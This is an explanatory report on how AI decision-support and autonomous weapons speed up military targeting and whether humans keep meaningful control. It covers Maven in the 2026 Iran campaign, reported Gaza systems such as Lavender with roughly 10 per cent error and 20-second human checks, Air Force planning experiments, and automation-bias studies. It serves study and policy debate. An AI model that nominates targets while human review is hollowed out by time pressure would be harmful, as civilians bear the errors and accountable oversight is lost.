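# Keeping the speed of AI-enabled military decisions under human control without halting development

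## What do decision speed and human control mean in military AI?

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that once needed trained people, such as reading satellite images, choosing targets, planning attacks and steering drones. It appeals to commanders largely because it is fast. A staff working by hand may need days to get from a photograph to an air strike, while AI can do parts of that work in seconds. International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, still requires people to distinguish civilians from fighters and to take precautions before they attack. Governments, lawyers and officers disagree about whether people can keep doing this at the speed AI allows, and whether keeping control would mean halting the technology's development.

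Until recently, diplomats treated human control of military AI mostly as a question about autonomous weapons, which attack without further human action. But armed forces also use AI to advise human decision-makers. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) argue that control can fail in these cases too, even when a human approves every strike.

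### The decision cycle and the targeting cycle

The standard model of fast military decision-making comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel. His decision cycle, or OODA loop, has four steps: observe, orient, decide and act. The action changes the situation, so the cycle starts again. According to *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Boyd first developed the idea to explain air combat in the Korean War. The lesson for commanders is that whoever completes the cycle faster gains an advantage.

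Suppose an army wants to destroy a warehouse where the enemy may be storing artillery shells. Drones and satellites photograph the building (observe). Analysts compare the pictures with other reports and conclude that the trucks outside carry shells (orient). A commander approves an attack (decide), an aircraft drops a bomb (act), and new photographs start the next cycle. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-support software that sorts raw intelligence into a coherent picture for the first two steps, then generates and ranks options for the third. Here, it might count trucks across thousands of images, flag the building as a probable depot and list several ways of attacking it.

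Boyd's loop describes a single decision-maker. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) points out that it leaves out who may authorise what and how information passes between levels of command. A real strike involves many people, and the targeting cycle is the procedure that connects their work. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the cycle into six phases. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute condense several countries' versions into four in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. Those four are enough to follow the warehouse example.

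1. A commander sets the goals, here to cut the enemy's supply of shells. Blanchard and Bruun consider direct AI support at this level more an aspiration than a reality, though software for wargames may influence goals indirectly.
2. The staff identify targets, list them in order of priority and match each with a weapon. Forces reportedly use AI here already, to nominate targets from correlations in large bodies of data. It could also help estimate what the blast would do to the houses next door.
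3. The force carries out the attack. Software can check whether the trucks are still there and suggest which aircraft is free. Autonomous weapons operate only in this phase.
4. The staff assess the damage, and AI can help them judge what the bomb destroyed.

Planners can schedule an attack on a warehouse in advance because it stays where it is. US doctrine calls this deliberate targeting. If a truck full of shells drives away, the staff must use dynamic targeting, a quicker procedure for targets outside the current plan, with the steps find, fix, track, target and engage. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes a US air planning cycle that takes 72 hours for deliberate targets, a timetable from the Vietnam War, while only a small number of aircraft wait on alert for dynamic ones.

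The order to attack comes late in the targeting cycle, but software may influence the choice of target much earlier. A program that ranks possible targets in the second phase affects which buildings people examine. An officer who later approves a strike on a warehouse is choosing from a list that software has already narrowed.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Decision-support systems have existed since the 1970s, when they relied on elaborate handwritten decision trees. Wood and colleagues explain that developers now increasingly train them on data instead. The literature has no single clear definition of these systems, so Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe AI-enabled ones by six functions.

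| Function | What the software does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ingest | Gathers and connects many kinds of data in close to real time | Imagery, sensor reports, weather and supply records enter one knowledge base |
| Generate | Produces information that fits one user's role | An artillery officer sees likely threats and the units best able to fire on them |
| Enable | Lets users build their own displays, reports and workflows | A watch officer arranges the screen around one assigned task |
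| Automate | Carries out routine steps that follow a decision | The Maven Smart System, a US targeting platform, sends fire orders to artillery units after a person approves them |
| Share | Gives other authorised users a common picture | The software filters information by classification and need to know |
| Interface | Exchanges data directly with other military systems | Target details pass straight into the artillery's own command system |

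The last function removes the need to retype information by hand, which Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider a benefit because retyping is slow and causes errors. Blanchard and Bruun also see a risk, because the more directly software connects to a weapon, the less there is to stop a wrong output from causing harm.

Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. If a decision-support system mislabels a school as an ammunition warehouse, the error causes harm only if a person acts on it. An autonomous weapon that makes the same error attacks the school unless something stops it.

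Automatic fire long predates current AI. Since the 1980s, Patriot, a US ground-based air-defence system, and Aegis, a combat system for warships, have had modes that engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically once operators switch the mode on. Patriot also has a manual mode in which the operator decides whether to fire. The same equipment can therefore support a human decision or act as an autonomous weapon, depending on the mode. For this reason, Blanchard and Bruun suggest that policy should consider how a force sets up and uses a system, including who may authorise which level of automation, as well as the type of system it has bought.

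### Four meanings of speed

People often confuse four quantities when they argue about the speed of military AI. Processing time is how long it takes to turn raw data into something usable, such as a list of probable depots. Decision time is how long a person has to consider one decision before its deadline. Throughput is the number of decisions a force makes in a period. The fourth is the time left to recall an action after someone has ordered it.

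Faster processing looks as if it should lengthen decision time. If software finds the warehouse in a minute instead of a day, the commander seems to have gained most of a day. Whether that happens depends on what the force does with the gain. Take five officers who each spend an eight-hour shift reviewing targets, one officer to a target. The average time for each is:

review time per target = (number of reviewers × length of shift) ÷ number of targets

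With ten targets a day, each gets four hours of review. If the software nominates a hundred and the commander wants them all reviewed the same day, each gets 24 minutes. To keep reviewing each target for four hours, the force would need to go from five reviewers to 50.

Reports from Gaza describe a far steeper drop. Amoroso and colleagues cite investigations by the magazines +972 and Local Call, in which anonymous Israeli sources said that target production had risen from 50 a year to 100 a day. Another source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target marked by a program named Lavender. These accounts come from separate articles, so they are not a before-and-after measurement of one process, but they clearly point to higher throughput and shorter decision times. Amoroso and colleagues describe the resulting shortage of time as induced, because it came from pressure within the hierarchy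 to keep up with the machine.

In other settings, time is inherently short. A nuclear missile typically takes less than 30 minutes from launch to impact, and supporters of AI in early warning hope that faster detection will give leaders more of that time to decide. Amoroso and colleagues doubt it. Even a highly accurate system may occasionally raise a false alarm, so someone has to check each alert, and this takes longer when the software's reasoning is opaque. If, for example, AI saved four minutes of processing but added six minutes of checking, leaders would have two minutes less to decide. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, gives a more extreme example: defensive systems on armoured vehicles that destroy incoming rockets within milliseconds. No procedure can include human review in that time.

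Some of the work before a strike cannot go faster either. A careful staff would watch the warehouse to learn who comes and goes, a routine that militaries call a pattern of life. Ruben Stewart and Georgia Hinds, advisers at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), observe in the ICRC's *Algorithms of War* (2023) that civilians create these patterns in real time, so software cannot shorten the watching. Old footage is a poor substitute if conditions have changed. They cite the US drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians during the city's evacuation. The head of US Central Command said afterwards that there had been no time to develop a pattern of life.

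The time left to recall an action depends largely on the weapon. If an aircraft needs an hour to reach its target, the commander has up to an hour to call it back, provided the radio works. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, describes a missile that searches for its own target in an area without communications, where nobody can overrule it after launch. A commander who approves the aircraft's mission in a minute can therefore have more time to reverse the decision than one who deliberates for three days before firing the missile.

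### Human control and the "loop"

Human control is usually described by where a person stands in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, a weapon needs an operator to select and authorise specific targets. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists this 2012 US Defense Department definition alongside the alternatives. A human on the loop can stop an attack, but the system can choose and strike a target without that person's input. With the human out of the loop, the system does both without a supervisor.

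The King's Centre for Military Ethics' *Principles into Practice* warns that the meaning of these phrases depends on which loop the speaker has in mind and how much it covers. The missile that nobody can overrule has no human in the loop if the loop begins at launch, but it does if the loop begins with the commander's order. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the US directive on autonomy in weapons (Directive 3000.09), would drop the language because it implies continuous supervision that even existing conventional weapons do not have. On this view, the important thing is that a person accountable for the use of force makes an informed judgement beforehand.

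That is a fair objection where a commander knows roughly what the weapon will meet, such as enemy warships in open sea. It is weaker for decision-support systems, where a person is present for every decision but may still exercise little judgement. Americans for Responsible Innovation imagines a naval officer whose screen recommends a strike with 94 per cent confidence. The officer has time to read the score but not to ask what could account for the other six per cent. The officer approves the strike, and the log records a human authorisation.

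Human control requires more than that entry in the log. The officer must be able to understand the recommendation, refuse it, change it or stop the attack. According to Amoroso and colleagues, this includes checking whether the software's inferences are true and judging the likely effects of acting on them. Lack of time, pressure from superiors or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can take this ability away even when the approval step remains in place. Blanchard and Bruun say that a decision-support system in such conditions can become an autonomous weapon in practice.

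Control can also come well before the final approval. Military theory separates command, which sets the intent and starting conditions, from control, which adjusts them as events unfold. A commander who restricts a system in advance to one area, two hours and one type of target constrains every later strike, including those too fast for anyone to review. But the situation may change after the commander sets these limits. If families take shelter beside a targeted warehouse an hour later, the earlier judgement about civilian harm no longer holds.

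### Rules, halts and bans

Several proposals aim to preserve control while development continues. Data governance sets rules on where data comes from, how current and accurate it is, who may use or change it, and what records the force keeps. In the warehouse example, one such rule might require the date of the latest photograph to appear beside the recommendation. Oversight arrangements specify who reviews, limits or stops an AI-enabled process, when they do so, and what information they receive. Confidence-building measures between states, such as hotlines and advance notifications, can reduce mistrust and misreading without directly limiting any weapon. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, recommends measures of all three kinds.

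Calls to stop military AI would affect different stages of a system's life. Persi Paoli and Afina (2025), in *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, list design, development, testing, deployment and use among these stages. A halt to development would end work before a usable system exists. A halt to deployment would let that work continue but keep the resulting systems out of military units. A ban on particular uses would let forces field AI but forbid it for named tasks.

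Existing policy treats these stages differently. US rules require extra reviews before some autonomous weapons enter acquisition and again before forces field them, but according to Horowitz they do not limit research, prototyping or experiments. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have affirmed human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, which is the closest policy comes to restricting a specific use. However, the Arms Control Association notes that they have no agreed definitions and are not discussing how to enforce this principle.

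A halt or ban would also have to specify what it covers. "Military AI" includes software for supply planning and office paperwork as well as programs that nominate people for attack, and an objection to one may not apply to another. Wood and colleagues therefore want regulators to write rules that name the system and task they cover, instead of rules for "AI" in general.

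## How much faster has AI made military decisions?

The best-known figure for AI's effect on targeting compares staff numbers. In exercises, about 20 soldiers of the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco (2024), in *Building the Tech Coalition*, reported this after interviewing soldiers, officials and contractors and watching one exercise in June 2023. The 2003 cell handled urgent targets, and many regard it as the most efficient in US military history.

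Doing the same work with a hundredth of the people saves a great deal of labour, but the soldiers may have taken as long over each target as the staff of 2003 did. The comparison is also between exercises, which ended with live fire at practice targets, and a real war. Probasco leaves out operational details because the Army still uses the system, so outsiders cannot check how closely the two cells' work matched.

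The corps itself has sometimes been less enthusiastic. Its first test of Maven, in August 2020, did not go especially well, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco. *18th Airborne Corps' 'Tricky' AI Journey*, published by AFCEA, a professional association for military communications, reports that the corps's deputy commander, Brigadier General John Cogbill, gave the system a "C".

### How Maven saves time

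Maven grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and the software company Palantir is its main contractor. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around anything in live satellite or drone pictures that may be a target. A user selects a possible target, sees which aircraft or other weapons are nearby, and compares them by distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can then order the attack and watch the result on the same screen. Staff used to move this information by hand between eight or nine systems.

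Most of the time saved seems to come from automating this fetching and copying. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who founded Project Maven, recalled that analysts once spent about 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. At that ratio, if software did all the collecting instantly, a 100-minute job would take three minutes, with no less time spent on analysis. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up targeting without loss of rigour. Cukor's figures show how that could happen, but not that it has, because a commander may also use the software to demand more targets from the same analysts.

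Probasco reports that Army leaders hope units will make 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting both the targets they choose and those they dismiss. If a cell of 20 people split those decisions equally, with one person making each, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

Larger claims about Maven's speed are harder to assess. CSIS repeats an estimate from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, in which an anonymous intelligence official said that image recognition made targeting ten times faster and that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, added a fivefold increase. The estimate includes no specific task or baseline time, so it is impossible to tell what became faster.

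### The 2026 Iran war

Maven's largest known test in combat is Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a congressional subcommittee on 14 May that Maven and a second system, the War Data Platform, enabled US forces to strike "upwards of 13,000 targets" and cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). He also said that the time needed to synchronise targeting across the region fell from weeks to hours, and that Maven has over 50,000 users.

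These figures measure different things. The 13,000 is a count of targets hit over several weeks. The 50,000 measures how widely the military has adopted the software and includes people at many levels who may never review a target. "Weeks to hours" describes the time needed to coordinate different staffs' work. "Days into seconds" sounds most like a decision time, but Stanley does not say where the timeline starts or ends.

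Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, made a narrower claim in a video that the defence news site DefenseScoop reported on in March. Cooper said AI tools can turn "processes" that once took hours and sometimes days into seconds, while humans always make the final decision to shoot. His claim could be true even if the final decision takes as long as before. Stanley also had a reason to stress success, since the statement includes a request for Congress to support significant new investment.

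The number of strikes on the first day has attracted the most attention. Defense One (2026), drawing on military fact sheets, put it at more than 1,000 targets. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven but doesn't give the earlier number. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) quotes a more modest comparison from Admiral Cooper, who said the assault was nearly "double the scale" of the opening attack on Iraq in 2003, which would mean US forces had managed about half as much without Maven.

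The pace also fell after the first day. *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*, from the local television station WDEF, gives the total after two days. Successive editions of the *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026), from US Central Command (CENTCOM), give the later totals. The averages below are rough because the military rounded its totals.

| End of period | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous row | Source |
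|---|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | 1,000 | Defense One |
| First 48 hours | More than 1,250 | 250 | WDEF |
| Day 13 (12 March) | About 6,000 | 430 | CENTCOM |
| Day 29 (28 March) | More than 11,000 | 310 | CENTCOM |
| Day 38 (6 April) | More than 13,000 | 220 | CENTCOM |

If the speed of the software had determined the daily number, that number should have held steady or risen as staffs gained practice. The first day's strikes probably depended heavily on earlier planning. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said they followed "months, and in some cases, years" of planning against this set of targets, according to the U.S. Army's *Hegseth says 'Epic Fury' goals in Iran are 'laser-focused'*. Later strikes may also have depended on how many aircraft, weapons and worthwhile targets remained.

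None of the official accounts gives the information needed to work out the decision time per target: how many people reviewed each one, when they did it, how long they took and how many candidates they rejected. Dividing 24 hours by 1,000 targets gives 86 seconds per target, but this does not measure how long people spent on each one, because many people work on targets at the same time and staffs had studied some of these targets for years.

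### Gaza, Ukraine and China

There is a reported decision time for Gaza, though the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) dispute the account behind it. Most of what outsiders know comes from the +972 and Local Call investigations, which describe one program for targeting buildings and another for targeting people. The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, summarises the claim that Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) picks out buildings to bomb "almost automatically". Common Dreams, a progressive US news site, says Gospel generates dozens of these targets a day.

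According to the account in Fortune (2024), Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100, based on how many characteristics of a suspected militant they matched. High scorers went on a list of potential targets, which at one point held as many as 37,000 people. The Conversation describes a third program, Where's Daddy?, which alerted the military when people on the list returned home, often to their families.

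One officer described the 20-second check as normal early in the war. The officer mainly confirmed that the person was male (Longreads, 2024, quoting the original article). The army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence, although it knew that Lavender made errors in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were on it wrongly. At 20 seconds each, a single officer could approve every name in 26 eight-hour shifts.

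Earlier Israeli practice appears to have been slower. A Guardian report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, cites several people who worked on targets in previous wars. They said staff would discuss whether an individual was a legitimate target, and a legal adviser would then approve the decision. They did not say how long this took, so it is impossible to calculate a speed-up.

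The IDF denied in a statement to The Guardian that it uses any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. The IDF and the officers could both be right about these examinations, because the directives set out what analysts must do and the officers described what they actually did. But the two accounts contradict each other on whether Lavender picked out suspects.

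Fortune could not verify the anonymous sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that the evidence points to a greater interest in speed than in accuracy, but that nobody can fully test the claims unless the IDF opens its systems to outsiders. The increase in the number of targets produced is less disputed. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) observes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. The 20-second figure is best read as testimony about how some officers worked, since nobody has published timings for the whole force.

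There is even less information about Ukraine and China. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco mention Ukraine's Delta system and Chinese experiments with tactical and strategic decision support. They say such systems use AI to gather and sort intelligence, usually for targeting, but give no speeds for either country.

### The US Air Force's planning experiments

The closest thing to a controlled comparison is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Company programmers spend about two weeks building AI tools for one part of battle planning. Military crews then solve simulated problems with and without the tools.

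In the first experiment, in 2025, a US and Canadian staff worked through one scenario by hand and then a similar one with AI. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* reports the Air Force's finding that the staff made decisions seven times faster with AI and produced three times as many valid solutions. Machine errors were comparable to human ones. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, because the staff had already worked through a similar scenario before using AI. A stronger design would have given half the crews the AI tools first.

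DASH 2, in July 2025, tested only the choice of which available weapon system should attack a target that someone had already identified. The size of the speed-up in its results depends greatly on what one counts. Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the programme, said in DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* that the machines made recommendations 16 times faster. For another comparison, Major General Robert Claude said in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) that people produced three plans in about 16 minutes, while AI produced ten in roughly eight seconds.

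Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference from these times by comparing the time per plan, which was 320 seconds for people and 0.8 seconds for AI. If a commander only needs one set of options, however, the relevant comparison is 16 minutes against eight seconds, a 120-fold difference. None of these ratios include the time a person then needs to read the machine's plans, find mistakes and choose.

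That time could be considerable. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour. That is around 300 per problem, far more than anyone could compare by hand. The software ranked them, but ranking helps only if the best options are near the top. About 70 per cent of one company's recommendations were valid, so a list of 300 would contain about 90 invalid ones. The Air Force said that fixing a single algorithm would have raised the valid share above 90 per cent.

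Officials also described the errors differently. The Department of War said the software was about as accurate as humans, while Claude said the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The mistakes were subtle, such as choosing a sensor that does not suit the weather, and Claude concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The wrong sensor is harder to catch than an obvious blunder, which takes seconds to reject, because the reviewer must know both the equipment and the forecast.

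The third experiment, in September 2025, produced the most favourable result for AI. Crews from the United States, Canada and Britain had to plan complete courses of action, such as a strike with its refuelling and electronic support. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official Air Force account, people took about 19 minutes and 48 per cent of their options were viable. AI took less than a minute, and 97 per cent of the best tool's options were viable.

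Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave the crews unfamiliar problems and put them under stress. Both people and machines received a briefing package of about 20 pages, which people under pressure sometimes forgot. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up the spreadsheets and translated the written guidance into a form its software could use. The comparison is also uneven because it sets the best of several tools against a typical human result. None of the companies' six tools was ready for real operations.

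Generating courses of action is also just one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan. If every step took 19 minutes, the whole process would take 247, and cutting one step to a minute would save only about 7 per cent. To make the whole process much faster, the Air Force would have to speed up most of the other steps too.

In May 2026 it tried joining three steps: finding what actions a crew could take against a target, matching weapons to them and planning the supporting forces. *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* (Henley, 2026) describes how the organisers linked tools from different companies through a common interface. One captain said that a single task had taken the team 50 minutes to an hour, and that the tools let them finish five or six in the same time, which implies about ten minutes each. This is an estimate, not a timed measurement,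 and the team had gained a week's practice in between. It is still more useful than the 400-fold figure because it includes the human part of the work.

The full analysis was still under way when DefenseScoop covered the event in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* describes a further experiment but gives no times or error rates.

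### What software can shorten in the air tasking cycle

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco go through each stage of the 72-hour cycle for planning air strikes and judge where a decision-support system could help. Their assessment gives some idea of what these gains would mean for a whole process.

| Stage | Hours before flying begins | What software could do | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
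| Objectives and guidance | 72 to 60 | Outside the scope of their study | Set goals and priorities |
| Target development | 60 to 36 | Replace scattered spreadsheets and slides with one current list | Nominate and prioritise targets |
| Matching weapons and aircraft | 48 to 18 | Collect data on weapons, aircraft and crews, then draw up a schedule in minutes | Plan the missions, review the schedule and revise it |
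| Orders | 18 to 12 | Write the detailed orders almost at the push of a button | Review and approve them |

Scheduling offers the largest time saving. Planners must give each mission an aircraft, a crew, weapons, escorts and fuel from airborne tankers, and one change can disrupt all the other assignments. Parcel companies use algorithms to solve a similar problem. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco estimate that software and human review together might take a few hours, compared with the 12 to 18 hours planners need now. They doubt that AI can reliably choose the right weapon for each target or plan the details of a mission, which still takes experienced people.

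The three stages from target development to orders add up to 60 hours, but they overlap and so occupy 48 hours by the clock. The other 24 are the first 12, when commanders set objectives, and the last 12, between the orders and the start of flying. If AI made the three middle stages *s* times faster and left the rest alone, the cycle would last:

new cycle in hours = 24 + (48 ÷ *s*)

Making the software-assisted parts of the 72-hour cycle ten times faster would shorten the cycle to about 29 hours. Making them 400 times faster would shorten it to just over 24 hours, saving less than five more hours, because the remaining time is spent on steps the software has not touched. Even the tenfold case is optimistic, since it assumes that human review speeds up as much as the computing does.

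Commanders might value flexibility more than a shorter cycle. The target list closes 36 hours before flying begins, and adding to it later means changing aircraft, crews and tankers throughout the plan. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, one of the paper's two authors saw the commander, General Tommy Franks, grow frustrated at waiting three or four days to hit a couple of dozen known targets that had suddenly become urgent. Software could quickly work out how a late addition would affect the plan and offer planners a choice of revised schedules.

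It could also prevent some mistakes. If one headquarters moves a building to the no-strike list while another works from an old spreadsheet, aircraft may bomb a place that the military has already decided to spare. A single shared list would reduce that danger. But individual units keep much of the necessary data in documents with their own formats, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco consider getting access to it a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

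Faster planning can also move the delay somewhere else. The XVIII Airborne Corps can now direct artillery so quickly that its guns may run out of ammunition unless resupply speeds up. Software can plan the deliveries in minutes, but trucks still have to drive to the guns and aircraft have to fly to their targets.

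## What happens to human judgement when there is less time?

When software speeds up planning, the people who check its recommendations can become the bottleneck. The average time they have for each target is still their combined working time divided by the number of targets.

Suppose that in a hypothetical unit, software nominates 1,000 targets a day and 20 reviewers each work a 12-hour shift. Together they have 14,400 minutes, or 14.4 minutes per target. If a careful check takes 20 minutes, the unit needs 28 reviewers. If two people must check every target separately, it needs 56. These numbers are optimistic because they leave out meals, handovers and difficult cases that take an hour.

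Suppose the force keeps its 20 reviewers and they insist on 20 minutes per target. They clear 720 a day and leave 280. After a week, 1,960 targets are waiting, and a new one at the back of the queue will wait almost three days. A backlog grows whenever recommendations arrive faster than people can review them, even if the gap is small. While targets wait, trucks drive off and families move into buildings, so the oldest recommendations become the least reliable.

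The commander can find more reviewers, cap the number of recommendations, give some targets a lighter check or tell everyone to hurry. Hurrying is the easiest option, and a person still approves every target. The harm from hurrying depends on how people treat a machine's advice when they have little time.

### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias can lead people to act on a machine's wrong advice, or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice despite evidence that it is reliable.

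*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an early large test in a military setting. In it, 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, judged whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After answering, most participants saw a recommendation from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice.

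Willingness to follow the AI rose and then fell with people's knowledge and experience of AI. Those with the least changed their answer 20 per cent of the time, those in the middle up to 25 per cent and those with the most 16 per cent. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. Some of these changes were from a wrong answer to a right one, so these figures measure how readily people took advice, not how often it misled them. The survey dates from 2022, and public experience of AI has grown a lot since.

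In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in the same experiment. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the picture was enough to expose wrong advice. Cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, and the comparison group did so in 9.0 per cent.

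Those percentages include trials in which the AI was right. For trials with wrong advice only, the estimated rates are 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, from a statistical model that adjusts for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and practice scores. Adjusting for practice scores is important because the cadets were much better at the task. They got 77 per cent right in practice, while the public got 52 per cent, about what guessing would produce.

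Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps but say they cannot prove it. The cadets had also chosen a military career, volunteered for the study and taken part three years after the public did. They were students, so the result may not apply to officers who have spent years working with one system.

The study reports that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of trials, and concludes that aversion was far more common than bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The study says it counted only advice that contradicted the person's first answer, but cadets received AI advice in 44 per cent of rounds, or about 519 of the easier ones, and the analysis covers 516. It therefore seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. If so, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected good advice.

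Neither experiment can isolate the effect of time pressure. Participants had ten or seven seconds to identify each aircraft, but the difficulty of the image changed along with the time limit. In the earlier survey, people switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, which could be due to the time limit, the image or both.

### What time pressure changes

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, varied the time available independently of other factors. They paid people online to act as doctors for imaginary aliens, using a set of written rules to choose a medicine. Participants scored one point for the best medicine, half a point for an adequate one and nothing for a wrong one. The AI recommended the best medicine about 60 per cent of the time, an adequate one 20 per cent and a wrong one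 20 per cent.

In their second experiment, 316 people worked on puzzles for 20 minutes, some with a timer on screen. The timer showed a recommended time of 60 seconds per puzzle, but people could take longer. Some participants had no AI, some saw the AI's recommendation along with the puzzle, and some had to give their own answer before seeing it. Another group received a random mix of the three and is not included below.

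| Type of help | Timer | Seconds per puzzle | Average score | Wrong or second-best advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | No | 86 | 0.66 | n/a |
| No AI | Yes | 44 | 0.51 | n/a |
| AI advice shown at once | No | 76 | 0.77 | 41% |
| AI advice shown at once | Yes | 41 | 0.74 | 59% |
| Own answer first, then AI | No | 79 | 0.79 | 36% |
| Own answer first, then AI | Yes | 55 | 0.76 | 44% |

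When people saw the AI's advice immediately, they accepted much more bad advice under time pressure. Their average score hardly fell, but people without AI did far worse when rushed. Relying on the AI was often sensible for those who had it, because most of its advice was good and they had no time to work out every answer themselves.

Hurried people accept more bad recommendations in a given period, which the average score does not reflect and which would be serious in targeting. At 76 seconds per puzzle, a person gets through about 16 in 20 minutes, compared with about 29 at 41 seconds. Forty per cent of the recommendations were wrong or second-best. By a rough calculation from averages, the unhurried person would accept between two and three of these bad recommendations and the hurried person about seven. That is 2.7 times as many, partly because the hurried person defers more often (1.4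 times) but mainly because they make more decisions (1.9 times).

Experts can also be misled by AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathologists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half the images in each session had a time limit. AI made their estimates more accurate overall, but in about 7 per cent of the assisted cases a pathologist abandoned a correct judgement after seeing a wrong one from the AI.

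Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting errors were larger. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), from the same line of research, reports that reliance on the AI rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under time pressure, on a scale from zero (ignoring the AI) to one (adopting its answer). An earlier report on the experiment, *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), found no statistically significant effect of time pressure on overall accuracy.

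In that report, experts also changed a right judgement to a wrong one after using AI in 38 cases, and a wrong one to a right one in only 29. This can happen even though the average estimate improved, because the researchers called a judgement right if it fell on the correct side of a 25 per cent threshold, and a small shift can cross that threshold. Some of the 38 changes may not have been due to AI, since experts sometimes change their minds on a second look and no group repeated the task without AI.

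There is less military evidence on time pressure. For *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (2025), Salatino, Prével and colleagues had 36 cadets and officers in Brussels play drone operators, with and without AI advice. Participants had either 15 or four seconds to decide whether to attack. They attacked in 96 per cent of the cases that clearly justified it, 2 per cent of those that clearly did not, and 60 per cent of the dilemmas, in which an attack might harm civilians and holding back might endanger allied troops.

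The paper reports no effect of time pressure or AI on how often participants attacked, but their sense of responsibility fell. On a scale from −100 to 100, it averaged 75 without AI and 69 with it, and it was about two points lower when they had four seconds than when they had 15. These small changes in how people felt don't show that they made worse decisions. With 36 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on decisions. It also doesn't report responses to right and wrong advice separately, so it cannot measure automation bias.

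Tatasciore and Loft report a clearer result in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*. Participants accepted or rejected automated advice on which uncrewed vehicle to send on a mission. According to Salatino and colleagues, participants caught fewer of the system's errors when they had 12 seconds rather than 25.

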